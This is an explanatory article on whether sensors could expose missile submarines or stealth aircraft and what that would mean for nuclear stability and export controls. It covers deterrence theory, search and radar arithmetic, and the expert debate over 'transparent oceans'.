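# Restricting technologies that could upset military balances: submarine and stealth-aircraft detection, nuclear precedents and advanced AI

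## What it means for a technology to upset a military balance

Some military forces are valuable because they are hard to find. Missile submarines, which are nuclear-powered and carry nuclear ballistic missiles, survive by hiding in the ocean. Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that return little radar energy, so air defences detect them late or not at all. A technology that exposed such forces could upset the balance between rival states, and governments have sometimes tried to keep such technologies from their rivals.

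In November 2021 the US Commerce Department, in *Commerce Lists Entities Involved in the Support of PRC Military Quantum Computing*, announced that it was putting eight Chinese technology organisations on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled American goods, software or knowledge to an organisation on that list, and the department normally refuses it. The aim was to keep US technology out of Chinese quantum computing work with military uses, among which the department named "counter-stealth and counter-submarine applications" as well as the making and breaking of codes. (Computers are not the obvious tool for finding submarines. Quantum sensors are a likelier one: the political scientist Daryl Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, expects them to outdo traditional instruments, partly under the sea, though experts disagree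 about how hard it will be to make them robust.)

The phrase "upset a military balance" covers two rather different dangers that the department hoped to prevent. If China could locate American missile submarines, it might in the extreme case hope to attack the United States without suffering nuclear retaliation. Being able to detect American stealth aircraft would let it shoot down more of them in a conventional war.

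### Strategic stability and the second strike

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first, even in a crisis. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START arms talks, identified three broad meanings of the term, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The narrowest combines crisis stability, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, with arms race stability, the absence of incentives to build more of them. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted much of this thinking in their *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (June 1990, Bush Library), pledging to seek agreements that would help nuclear forces survive an attack and remove incentives for a first strike. They also listed "unexpected technological breakthrough" among the possible triggers of a nuclear war.

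Stability in this sense depends on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and be used to retaliate. Owning nuclear weapons is not enough, although RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) described a prevalent belief that the two superpowers were already in a stalemate. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) explains the mistake in this belief with the example of two gunfighters. Either man could kill the other with his pistol, but it was not certain that both would die, so there was an advantage in shooting first. If each man had been certain of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would have gained by shooting first.

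*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) quantifies this reasoning by comparing how badly a state would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and risked an enemy strike. A much cruder version of this comparison shows what a detection technology does.

Suppose that two rivals each keep ten missile submarines at sea and have no other nuclear weapons. If one state strikes first, it sinks every enemy submarine it can find, and the rest fire at its cities. If it waits, all ten enemy submarines fire at it, but only if the rival attacks. Let *p* be the chance of finding any given submarine, and *q* the leaders' estimate of the chance that the rival will attack if they hold back. The expected number of submarines that fire at the state is then 10(1 − *p*) if it strikes first and 10*q* if it waits. If damage is proportional to that number,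 the leaders will expect less damage from striking first whenever *q* exceeds 1 − *p*.

Damage may not grow that way. If the leaders can imagine nothing worse than a strike by one submarine, only the chance of missing at least one boat matters. That chance is 1 − *p*¹⁰, and *q* has to exceed it instead.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Survivors, on average | Chance that none survives | Fear of attack (*q*) above which striking first looks cheaper, if damage grows with each survivor | The same, if one survivor is as bad as ten |
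|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0% | never | never |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% | 20% | 89% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 10% | 65% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 5% | 40% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 1% | 10% |

When each side can find nearly all of the other's submarines, even a faint suspicion of attack makes it worth striking first, whereas no suspicion is enough when neither can find any. The figures assume that the chance of finding each submarine is independent of the others. This assumption favors the submarines, because a real breakthrough might well work against all ten boats or against none. In that case, a 90% chance of finding one would be close to a 90% chance of finding them all.

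The last two columns correspond roughly to the two sides of a long-running disagreement among nuclear strategists. Press describes an optimistic camp, which holds that even a small chance of losing a couple of cities will deter almost anyone, and a pessimistic camp, which wants retaliation to be both certain and very large because deterrence has to work on enraged or desperate leaders too. On the optimists' view, a sensor that finds half of a submarine force changes almost nothing. Press adds that almost all nuclear-armed governments have planned their own forces on the pessimists' view, which helps explain why a government might react to a detection technology long before it works well.

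Missile defences increase the danger, because an attacker that has sunk nine out of ten submarines may hope to shoot down the missiles fired by the tenth. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) recounts that Cold War theorists therefore wanted arms control to limit both defences that could absorb a "ragged" retaliatory blow and offensive weapons that could destroy nuclear forces.

Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. In the example, *q* is an estimate of what the other side will do, and the other side is making the same estimate. Once both can find 90% of the submarines, each government knows that its rival needs only a modest fear of attack to justify attacking first, which is a reason to raise *q*. Schelling (1958) called this a "multiplier" effect in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* and asked whether it could trap two rational players who both understood their predicament.

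A technology can do harm well short of that point. Press expects states that doubt the survival of their forces to build more weapons and hold them at higher alert. In *Introduction*, which opens a collection on emerging technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) add that such a state might plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an incoming attack, or give field commanders authority to fire in case they lose contact with the capital. Each step protects the ability to retaliate but also makes it easier for a false alarm to start a war.

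### Why detection matters more than firepower

A missile silo sits in a known place and relies on concrete for protection, so an attacker's chance of destroying it depends on the number, power and accuracy of the warheads used. By Press's figures, two warheads from an American Minuteman III missile had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today, because the missile's typical miss has shrunk from 183 metres to about 120. More numerous, powerful or accurate warheads don't help against a submarine in an unknown position, because the ocean is far too large to bombard at random. Schelling treated a submarine that nobody can detect as invulnerable, though he admitted that he was simplifying.

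Having more missiles is a good defense against a missile attack, because the number the attacker needs grows faster than the number the defender has. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and that each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of the country's. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400.

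Adding submarines is a less dependable answer to detection. If the enemy has a 90% chance of finding each boat, doubling the fleet from ten to twenty cuts the chance of losing every boat from 35% to 12%, but only if the enemy's chance of finding one boat doesn't depend on whether it finds the others. If one method exposes every boat of a given design, ten more boats of that design will be exposed too. Kent and colleagues concluded that, for nuclear forces in general, the types of forces and how a state bases them affect stability more than how many there are.

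A state can also learn to track submarines in secret. It has good reason to hide such progress, whereas thousands of new missiles are hard to conceal. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a rival's breakthrough could turn the safest part of a nuclear force into the most exposed part, and the owner might not notice.

Schelling argued that the US Navy had to keep looking for better ways to detect submarines, both to keep the Soviet Union from finding a method first and to learn how to hide American boats. Yet he also wrote that "perhaps we ought simultaneously to hope that the problem is insoluble", because submarines that neither side could find would let both sides wait. A government worried about a detection technology will therefore usually be working on it too.

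### How conventional balances differ

Better detection of stealth aircraft shifts the balance between attacker and defender by degrees. If a new radar lets the defender shoot down twice as many aircraft, the attacker loses more crews, changes its routes or fires from further away. That may decide a campaign, but it does not remove a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A radar that finds a third of the aircraft in a raid is already very useful. With submarines, the danger is concentrated near perfect detection, because a fleet that has a third of its submarines found still has plenty of missiles for retaliation.

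Conventional forces can still tempt a government to move first. Researchers at CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, point out that armed forces like to exploit surprise and achieve decisive results early, which adds pressure to act before the other side does.

Exposing stealth aircraft could help stability. Schelling distinguished weapons suited to a first strike, above all those that seek out the enemy's retaliatory forces, from weapons suited to striking back, and he thought most fell in between. A stealth bomber that can reach an enemy's missile launchers undetected is partly a first-strike weapon, and a radar that can detect it protects those launchers. A sensor that finds missile submarines has the opposite effect because it exposes retaliatory forces to attack. The Commerce Department put counter-stealth and counter-submarine work in one phrase, but their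 effects on the nuclear balance may differ in direction as well as size.

In practice, the nuclear and conventional balances are hard to separate. Many radars and command centres serve both kinds of forces. Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, warns that a state might mistake a conventional attack on these sites for the start of a nuclear strike and launch its own weapons while it still could. Similarly, a navy hunting attack submarines may find and sink a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. Trinkunas and Lin describe the worry that an attacker might deliberately use non-nuclear weapons against nuclear forces, expecting its victim to hesitate to respond with nuclear ones.

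### Non-proliferation, arms control and the choice of response

Non-proliferation means keeping a capability from spreading to those who lack it, whether or not its holders give it up. In the earlier example of two states with ten submarines each, if only one has a working submarine-finder and tries to stop the other from getting one, that is non-proliferation. Arms control means limits that rivals accept on their own forces or conduct, such as an agreement between the two states that neither will deploy the device. NATO's *Conventional arms control* (2026) uses "arms control" more loosely, for almost any agreed restraint on weapons, including restraints on their spread. The narrower sense is more useful here because it shows who gives something up.

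Under non-proliferation, the holder gives up little and keeps its advantage. The state with the sensor can still find its rival's submarines, and the rival still has reason to put its forces on hair-trigger alert. Schelling wrote of such lopsided safety that if the enemy has to worry about a surprise attack on its forces, "we have to worry about it too". Not everyone accepts this. Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making nuclear arsenals harder to hide, and they recommend that the United States improve its ability to destroy those of others. Arms control requires more, since each side must give up an advantage and be able to check that the other has done so. It need not mean fewer weapons, however. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, described it as military cooperation between potential enemies to make retaliatory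 forces more secure.

Export control is narrower than either. It legally requires exporters to get a licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge to a foreign buyer. Much of what it covers is dual-use, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, the opening part of the US export rules, defines as having civil uses as well as uses in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. A sensitive magnetometer can help a geologist look for ore or a navy look for a submarine, so restricting it also burdens the geologist.

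A government that fears a technology has roughly seven responses open to it, and it can combine them.

- If it leads in the field, it can keep its research secret, so that rivals neither copy the technology nor learn that it works.
- It can deny exports, refusing rivals the parts, software and knowledge they would need to build the technology themselves.
- It can form a supplier regime, a group of exporting states that apply a common control list, so that a buyer cannot simply go to the next seller.
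- It can negotiate a limit with its rivals, such as the measures Klare proposes to prevent swarms of autonomous weapons from attacking missile submarines.
- It can develop the technology but show restraint in using it, for instance by not trailing a rival's missile submarines, in the hope that the rival will do likewise.
- It can adopt countermeasures, whether quieter submarines, a more varied nuclear force or, as Trinkunas and Lin suggest, false data that leave an attacker unsure of what its sensors have found.
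- It can sabotage or bomb the rival's programme, at the risk of starting the war it wanted to avoid; NATO excludes military force from its definition of non-proliferation.

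## Testing whether a sensor threatens missile submarines

Before choosing among these responses, a government needs to know whether the technology it fears would work. A sensor that detects a submarine in a trial may still not threaten a fleet. An attacker hoping to escape retaliation has to search the ocean, detect an object, identify it as a missile submarine rather than a whale or a decoy, track it, and destroy it at nearly the same time as every other missile submarine at sea. Navies call this strategic anti-submarine warfare.

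The attacker's chance of failure compounds across tasks and boats. If eight boats are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of completing each of those five tasks against each boat, its chance of completing all forty is about 1.5%. Even if the chance for each task were 99%, at least one boat would survive about a third of the time.

### Searching an ocean

A searcher moving through the sea examines a strip of water whose width, called the sweep width, is twice the range at which the sensor can detect a submarine. If the submarine kept still, the searcher could cover the patrol area in adjacent strips and be sure of finding it. But a moving submarine may wander into water that the searcher has already covered.

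The standard formula for this case treats the search as random. In each short interval the searcher sweeps a small fraction of the patrol area, and the boat escapes unless it happens to be there. Multiplying all these chances of escape together gives the probability of finding the boat within a time *t*:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*wvt*/*A*)

Here *w* is the sweep width, *v* the searcher's speed and *A* the patrol area, so *wvt*/*A* is the area swept divided by the patrol area. With several searchers, their swept areas add up.

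If searchers with a sweep width of 20 km move at 10 km/h to stay quiet, each covers 200 square kilometres an hour, or about 100,000 in 21 days. A hundred of them would sweep about 10 million square kilometres in that time. If the patrol area is also 10 million square kilometres, about the size of Canada, the ratio of area swept to patrol area is 1 and the chance of finding any given boat is 63%. The chance of finding all eight is 0.63 to the eighth power, or about 2.5%. A hundred searchers is also twice the number of attack submarines the US Navy had in 2022 (Stefanick, 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*).

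| Area swept, as a multiple of the patrol area | Searchers needed to do it in 21 days | Chance of finding a given boat | Chance of finding all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 39% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 100 | 63% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 200 | 86% | 31% |
| 3 | 300 | 95% | 66% |
| 5 | 500 | 99% | 95% |

These odds strongly favor the submarines, but they could change quickly. A sensor with five times the range would help the attacker as much as 400 extra searchers, turning near-certain failure into probable success. The useful measure of a new sensor is therefore the factor by which it multiplies the area swept.

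Small fleets get less protection. Britain and France each have four missile submarines and can count on having only one at sea. Against a single submarine, the attacker's chance in the example rises from 2.5% to 63%.

### From a detection to a sinking

The formula assumes a perfect sensor, which never misses a boat within its range and never reports one that isn't there. With a real sensor, the operator has to trade one error against the other, because a setting sensitive enough to detect a faint submarine also mistakes more noise for submarines. A system might check each of 10 million square kilometres of ocean once an hour. If it wrongly reports a submarine in one check out of 100,000, it will produce 100 false alarms an hour and at most eight true ones.

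A searcher that meets a false contact after every ten hours of searching, and needs five hours to investigate it, spends a third of its time on false alarms. False alarms also confuse tracking, because a computer that links successive detections into a path can link several false ones into a plausible path for a submarine that doesn't exist. Stefanick points to theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system loses its targets even with unlimited computing power.

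The attacker must also track each submarine it finds until it has found them all, because sinking the first one immediately would warn the others. If it loses contact with a submarine travelling at 10 km/h, a day later the boat could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 240 km, an area of about 180,000 square kilometres. A single searcher from the example would need 38 days to sweep that area once.

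A beacon secretly fixed to each hull would make the search unnecessary. But Stefanick notes that a signal strong enough to reach the attacker would also reveal the beacon to the submarine's owner, who controls the port and can inspect the hull.

### Sonar and magnetic detection

Navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, which travels much farther in water than light or radio waves do. Passive sonar uses an array of underwater microphones to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller, and it emits no sound that would reveal the pursuer. Its main weakness is that it gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the pursuer has to manoeuvre to locate the submarine.

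The range of passive sonar varies with the submarine's speed and the type of array. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, that estimated the distances at which American equipment could detect Chinese submarines. A long array on the seabed would detect a fast submarine at 50 to 90 km and a slow one at 5 to 63 km. An array towed behind a ship would detect the slow one at only 1 to 6 km. Missile submarines on patrol move slowly, and the best are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

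*Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the sea areas it examined, which makes submarines harder to detect there.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it works against a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, and can change course to avoid the searcher. A navy can reduce this problem by placing several silent receivers away from the transmitter, so that the submarine is unsure where they are. These networks suit a navy that is guarding its own waters and doesn't mind being heard.

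Magnetic sensors detect submarines by the distortion a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. This distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so at ten times the distance it is a thousandth as strong. A sensor that is a thousand times as sensitive therefore has only ten times the range. A tenfold improvement in sensitivity would slightly more than double the range, as Coy (2025) notes in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*.

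Stefanick puts the range of magnetic detection at about 1 km. Some people claim that quantum magnetometers, which use quantum effects to measure magnetic fields more precisely, could detect a missile submarine at 6 km. They would have to be roughly 200 times as sensitive as a detector with a 1 km range. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, wrote in 2025 that quantum magnetometers could in theory work at tens of kilometres. Even a range of 20 km would require 8,000 times the sensitivity.

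Aircraft can carry magnetometers, so the cube law alone does not determine whether these sensors threaten submarines. A magnetometer a thousand times better would have a range of 10 km, and therefore the same 20 km sweep width as the searchers in the example, but an aircraft carrying it at 400 km/h would travel forty times as fast as they do. Fifty such aircraft would sweep 10 million square kilometres in about 25 hours, if they could somehow stay in the air over a distant ocean.

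Background noise is probably the stronger obstacle. Coy notes that the operator still has to tell a submarine's distortion of the magnetic field from natural changes, and a more sensitive instrument also picks up more of those changes. Stefanick thinks magnetic detection would also be easy to fool with decoys that imitate a submarine's magnetic effect.

### Satellites, lidar and drones

A moving submarine leaves a wake that can spread up to the surface and disturb it slightly. Satellites with synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into a detailed image, can sometimes detect this disturbance, even at night and through cloud. American and Soviet researchers worked on the idea from the 1970s. In both the Chinese simulations that Stefanick reviews and the published American work, the chance of detection drops sharply when the wind is strong or the submarine is slow or deep, and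 missile submarines on patrol are both slow and deep.

Lidar measures the reflections of laser pulses and can reach some way below the sea surface. Chinese scientists planning an ocean research satellite called Guanlan alarmed some Western analysts by describing its lidar as a step towards a "transparent ocean", but the scientists meant only the upper layers. Stefanick calculates what a satellite lidar would need to hunt submarines. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7 km a second, so it must fire about 2,000 pulses a second to land three on a hull 10 metres wide. At one joule per pulse, the laser needs two kilowatts, while laser weapons start at around ten. The laser would scan only a thin line of water beneath the satellite, and it fails under cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait between half and four-fifths of the time.

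Drones could multiply the number of searchers, but underwater they can barely communicate with each other or with their operators. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, as saying that "basic problems of physics" limit how far, how fast and how much a navy can communicate with them. Furgolle (2026), writing for the French institute Ifri, names communications and endurance as the drones' main limits.

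Stefanick shows how limited endurance increases the number of drones needed. No drone could follow a missile submarine for a whole patrol, so each would have to hand over to another nearby. If a drone can signal its replacement from 10 km away (a generous assumption that would require a noisy transmitter), a drone must be waiting every 10 km. Covering 10 million square kilometres would therefore take 100,000 drones, not counting those under repair or in transit.

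A Chinese naval academy calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 km at about 9 km/h, enough for less than two weeks of slow pursuit. At double that speed, it could travel only 560 km.

Surface drones can use radio, carry more fuel and stay out for months. Stupples reports that the US Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship, has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for long periods without human help. This is progress in tracking, but it is little evidence that drones can find a submarine in the open ocean. Diesel-electric boats must also regularly come near the surface for air to recharge their batteries, which nuclear-powered boats never need to do. In December 2025 Ukraine hit a Russian submarine with an underwater drone, but the submarine was in port at Novorossiysk, so Ukraine did not have to search for it at sea.

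The United States and China are both spending on large underwater drones. O'Connor reports that the American Orca is about five years late. China showed two very large models at a parade in September 2025, though Jones says there is no way to know whether they are operational. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China could easily end up ahead in fielding new undersea systems over 10 to 15 years, and that the challenge was growing especially in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. Short distances there make communications and endurance less of a problem.

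Stupples also expects internet cables on the seabed to serve as microphones, since passing pressure waves slightly strain the glass fibres inside. But a cable lies along a fixed line. Even if it detected a submarine crossing, a navy would still have to identify the submarine and reach it before the area it could be in grew too large to search.

### Machine learning applied to sonar

Machine learning applied to passive sonar was the only technology examined in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) that improved detection. A neural network trained on recordings can pick out a submarine's sound from the noise of shipping, waves and marine life better than older software can. Sanchez judged the gains to be incremental.

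There is physical reason to expect that, because software can make better use of the sound that reaches the microphones but can't recover a signal that the ocean has scattered or drowned out. Stefanick found that published neural networks still perform worse as the submarine's sound sinks into the background, and that the best results come from combining them with models of ocean physics. Nobody had published a thorough test of how well the networks work when noise and water conditions change.

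A neural network also has to be trained on recordings of the submarines it is meant to detect, and a navy that can rarely find American missile submarines will have few of these. It will have plenty of recordings from its own coastal waters, where it can leave microphones in place for years and knows which vessels passed. Machine learning can also generate convincing false signals for decoys, although replaying a recording of a submarine already works fairly well.

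DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) describes a paper by engineers at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, who built a system that combines data from sonar buoys and underwater microphones with temperature and salinity measurements. The system reportedly located its target about 95% of the time, even when the submarine zigzagged or released decoys.

But all of this took place in computer simulations, which include only the noise that their designers put in, and a success rate means little without the rate of false alarms. The system also needs sensors that are already in the right part of the sea. Asia Times reports that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, made a similar point about Chinese claims that only 5% of submarines would survive. They noted that such a system would need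 layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on the sounds of its targets. Even if the system did have a 95% chance of finding each submarine, its chance of finding all eight would be 66%.

### The dispute over "transparent oceans"

Researchers who reach opposite conclusions about the future of submarines have mostly used different methods. Sanchez estimated what each sensor could detect, to within about a factor of ten. In a talk at MIT, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez explained that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what limits detection today, while satellites and lidar would need implausibly large advances. Sanchez concluded that these technologies are highly unlikely to threaten missile submarines in the coming decades.

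Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, analysed whole campaigns and argued that new technology will protect missile submarines faster than it threatens them, for 20 years and beyond. Jones and David Victor, in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), concluded that the laws of physics "for now" keep the seas far from transparent. They argue, as *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises it, that stealth and not connectivity will decide who has the advantage undersea. (Stefanick is also affiliated with Brookings, so these are not entirely independent opinions.)

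*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) puts the likelihood that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s at 80%. A panel based at the Australian National University identified ten relevant issues, such as batteries, underwater communication and new sensors, and judged how strongly progress on each would affect the others. It then combined these judgments with opinions drawn from published papers, using Intelfuze, software designed for intelligence analysts. The panel did not calculate detection ranges. When it varied its assumptions about geography and about submarines' ability to hide, the estimate ranged from 71% to 88%.

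The result depends heavily on the panel's inputs. The panel put every opinion on whether a detection technology would advance far enough at either 65% or 90%, and every link it judged between issues at either 75% or 90%, so a high result was hard to avoid. A single think-tank report from 2015 supplied evidence on eight of the ten issues. The panel used a paper about detecting sharks by traces of DNA in seawater to form the opinion that new sensors were 90% likely to be able to detect the next generation of quiet submarines. It warned against reading scientific precision into its numbers and preferred to say "likely".

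The panel's approach can allow for sensors that no one has thought of yet, which Sanchez and Stefanick cannot assess. Such sensors could emerge over thirty years, particularly if AI speeds up research. The panel also used a less demanding standard. It called an ocean transparent if sensors could detect large objects in it, which falls well short of tracking and destroying a whole fleet at once. Both views could be right, since submarines might be safe until the 2040s and much easier to detect after that.

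Stupples's forecast is harder to reconcile with the sceptics' views because its date is much closer. Stupples suggests that by the 2030s, swarms of drones, quantum magnetometers, cables and AI that fuses their data may make the oceans as transparent to sensors as radar made the skies. The article concedes that this "remains technically ambitious" and gives no figures for false alarms or the number of platforms needed. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues less specifically that the US military should think of drones able to track its missile submarines as a matter of "when" and not "if". Such drones also depend on better propulsion, energy storage and sonar.

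The sceptics have the better case for the next decade or two, because they show how large the obstacles are and anyone can check their calculations. The main reason for caution is that they work from unclassified research. A rival could keep a better algorithm secret, but it would find it much harder to hide the thousands of sensors, satellites or drones needed to use it across an ocean. Stefanick expects that the United States would detect such a system early enough to develop jamming and decoys.

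### Why Russian and Chinese submarines face a different risk

American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, usually without an escort. They are safe because an enemy can't complete the first step, the search. Russian and Chinese boats leave from ports close to American allies and have historically been noisier, so they stay in defended waters near home that strategists call bastions. Russia's are probably the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's include the South China and Yellow Seas. Stefanick assumes that each country's bastions cover about 3 million square kilometres.

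Searching a bastion is hard but conceivable. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines hunting five missile submarines. Two hunters are assigned to each boat and know in advance which fifth of the bastion it is in. With a 20 km sweep width and a speed of 10 km/h, they would need about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding any given boat. The chance of finding all five would be 77% after 180 days, but only about 10% after 60. Searching for both Russian and Chinese boats this way would occupy 20 of roughly 50 American attack submarines, which the navy would also want for tasks such as protecting aircraft carriers in a war over Taiwan.

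A navy that follows missile submarines from port does not have to search for them. The United States tracked Soviet submarines this way during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Newer Russian boats are much quieter. Opinions differ on how easy Chinese boats are to find. DW says enemy sensors can easily locate those operating in the shallows off Hainan, but a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not be highly certain of finding them once a crisis had begun. Shallow water also distorts sound, and east of Hainan a small change of direction can weaken it by a further factor of 100 to 1,000.

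The hunters are in danger too, because the defender is searching for them. If a hunter runs into the defender's sensors three times as often as it runs into missile submarines, there is a 75% chance that the defender will detect it before it detects its target. The defender can raise that chance by adding sensors. A missile submarine can also lead a pursuer past microphones on the seabed, a manoeuvre known as "delousing". Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises a drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and can travel 1,400 km. Both countries also have large stocks of naval mines.

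This protection depends on Russia and China controlling the air and the surface above the bastion. That requires ships and aircraft that can't then be used elsewhere, and a long conventional war could wear down those defences. Quiet attack submarines nearby are the main danger to Russian and Chinese boats, whereas American boats would be at risk from a sensor that works across whole oceans.

The same technology can therefore have opposite effects depending on who owns it. Short-range sensors and drones add little to the threat against American missile submarines in the open ocean, but they help China and Russia protect theirs. Denying China such equipment would make American attack submarines safer and China's retaliatory force easier to hunt.

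## Testing whether a sensor threatens stealth aircraft

A submarine hunter has to find a whole fleet at once, but an air defence only has to find the aircraft that come to it. However, it has only minutes to act, and it must locate an aircraft precisely enough to hit it with a missile. A new sensor threatens stealth aircraft if it gives the defender much more time or locates them that precisely.

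### How radar range depends on the target

A radar sends out radio waves and detects the echo. The waves spread out on the way to the aircraft, so their strength falls with the square of the distance, and the echo spreads out in the same way coming back. The returning signal therefore weakens with the fourth power of distance. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *The Radar Range Equation* gives the received power as:

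*P*ᵣ = *P*ₜ *G*ₜ *G*ᵣ *λ*² *σ* / ((4π)³ *R*⁴)

Here *P*ₜ is the transmitted power, *G*ₜ and *G*ᵣ measure how tightly the two antennas focus, *λ* is the wavelength and *R* the distance. The radar cross-section, *σ*, expresses the strength of the aircraft's reflection as an area in square metres. If *P*ᵣ is set to the weakest echo that the receiver can detect, the equation gives the maximum range:

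*R* = *K* × *σ*^(1/4)

where *K* combines everything except the target. Doubling the range takes 16 times the power. The fourth root also limits the aircraft designer, who has to cut the cross-section 16-fold to halve the range. But designers can reduce cross-sections by factors of thousands, and nobody can build radars thousands of times as powerful. In the Academy's example, a one-megawatt radar detects a target of one square metre at 472 km, and a target with a thousandth of that cross-section at 84 km.

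The table applies the relation to a radar that detects an ordinary aircraft at 400 km. It assumes that the aircraft flies straight at the radar at 900 km/h.

| Reduction in cross-section | Detection range | Warning time | Area covered | Radars needed to span a 1,600 km border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 km | 27 minutes | 100% | 2 |
| 16-fold | 200 km | 13 minutes | 25% | 4 |
| 1,000-fold | 71 km | 5 minutes | 3% | 12 |
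| 10,000-fold | 40 km | under 3 minutes | 1% | 20 |

Such radars, placed 400 km apart, can each detect ordinary aircraft as far away as the next radar. Against an aircraft with a ten-thousandth of the cross-section, they leave 320 km gaps in coverage, and a pilot who knows where the radars are can fly through. Closing the gaps takes five times as many radars along a border, or 25 times as many over a whole country.

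Ordinary aircraft can also avoid radar by flying low, because the Earth's curvature hides them. A ground radar can detect an aircraft at an altitude of 10 km from about 400 km away, but one at 100 metres from only about 40 km away. Stealth gives a high-flying aircraft roughly the protection an ordinary one gets by flying low, without the extra fuel use or exposure to guns.

A single figure for an aircraft's radar cross-section is a simplification. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* notes that the cross-section varies with the angle of view and the frequency of the radar. An aircraft that is very hard to detect from the front may be much easier to detect from the side. Governments keep the real figures secret.

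### Four ways to detect a stealth aircraft

Since extra power helps so little, the main counters to stealth use a different wavelength, a different angle or a different signal. *Low Observable Principles, Stealth Aircraft and Anti-Stealth Technologies*, a paper from the Hellenic Air Force Academy, describes Russia and China as the leaders in countering stealth and the United States as the leader in stealth.

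Designers shape and coat stealth aircraft mainly to defeat missile-guidance radars, which use wavelengths of a few centimetres. Fine shaping and thin coatings matter much less against low-frequency radar, whose waves are a metre or two long, comparable in size to a tail fin or a wing edge. SOFREP's *Why WWII Radars Can Still Detect Modern Stealth Aircraft* notes that Second World War radars used such wavelengths, which made them large and gave them poor resolution.

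A radar beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. A radar with two-metre waves and a 20-metre antenna has a beam about six degrees wide, which spans 20 km at a distance of 200 km. Comparing signals within the beam might locate the aircraft to within a couple of kilometres. That is accurate enough to send a fighter to look, but not to guide a missile to the target.

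A stealth aircraft's shape deflects much of a radar's energy away from the transmitter, and receivers at other sites may pick up that energy. These receivers emit nothing, so the attacker has trouble finding them, as with the networks of silent sonar receivers that navies use. But the aircraft deflects the energy in particular directions, so a receiver in the wrong place gets little of it, and coatings absorb some before it reaches any receiver. The sites also need precise timing and good communications, and the attacker can still bomb the transmitter unless the defender relies on civilian broadcasts.

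**Infrared search.** Engines and air friction heat an aircraft, and an infrared sensor can detect that heat without emitting anything. Designers can reduce the heat from a powerful jet engine only so far, as 19FortyFive notes, and stealth fighters are relatively more vulnerable to infrared weapons than to radar. Infrared's main weakness is range. Radar can search hundreds of kilometres of sky in most weather, whereas cloud blocks infrared and a single infrared sensor gives a target's direction but not its distance.

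**Locating the aircraft's own signals.** Aircraft transmit when they use their radar, radios or data links. The Czech VERA system locates aircraft by picking up these transmissions. A Czech news agency report reproduced in the Army of the Czech Republic's *VERA S/M Passive Surveillance System* describes three small receivers placed several dozen kilometres apart. The army gives a range of 400 to 500 km. Under American pressure, Prague declined to sell one version of VERA to China.

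The system compares the times at which a signal reaches each receiver. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a signal reaches one receiver a microsecond before another, the aircraft is 300 metres closer to the first. The positions that fit this difference form a hyperbola. A third receiver gives a second hyperbola, and the aircraft is where the two cross. If the receivers are 40 km apart and their timing is off by a tenth of a microsecond, the estimated position of an aircraft 400 km away will be off by about 300 metres sideways and considerably more in distance.

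The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Vera S/M* (2018) overstates this method's ability to detect stealth aircraft. VERA can locate a stealth fighter that is transmitting, just as it can locate an airliner, but not one whose pilot keeps every transmitter off. Staying silent still limits the pilot, who cannot search with radar or share data freely.

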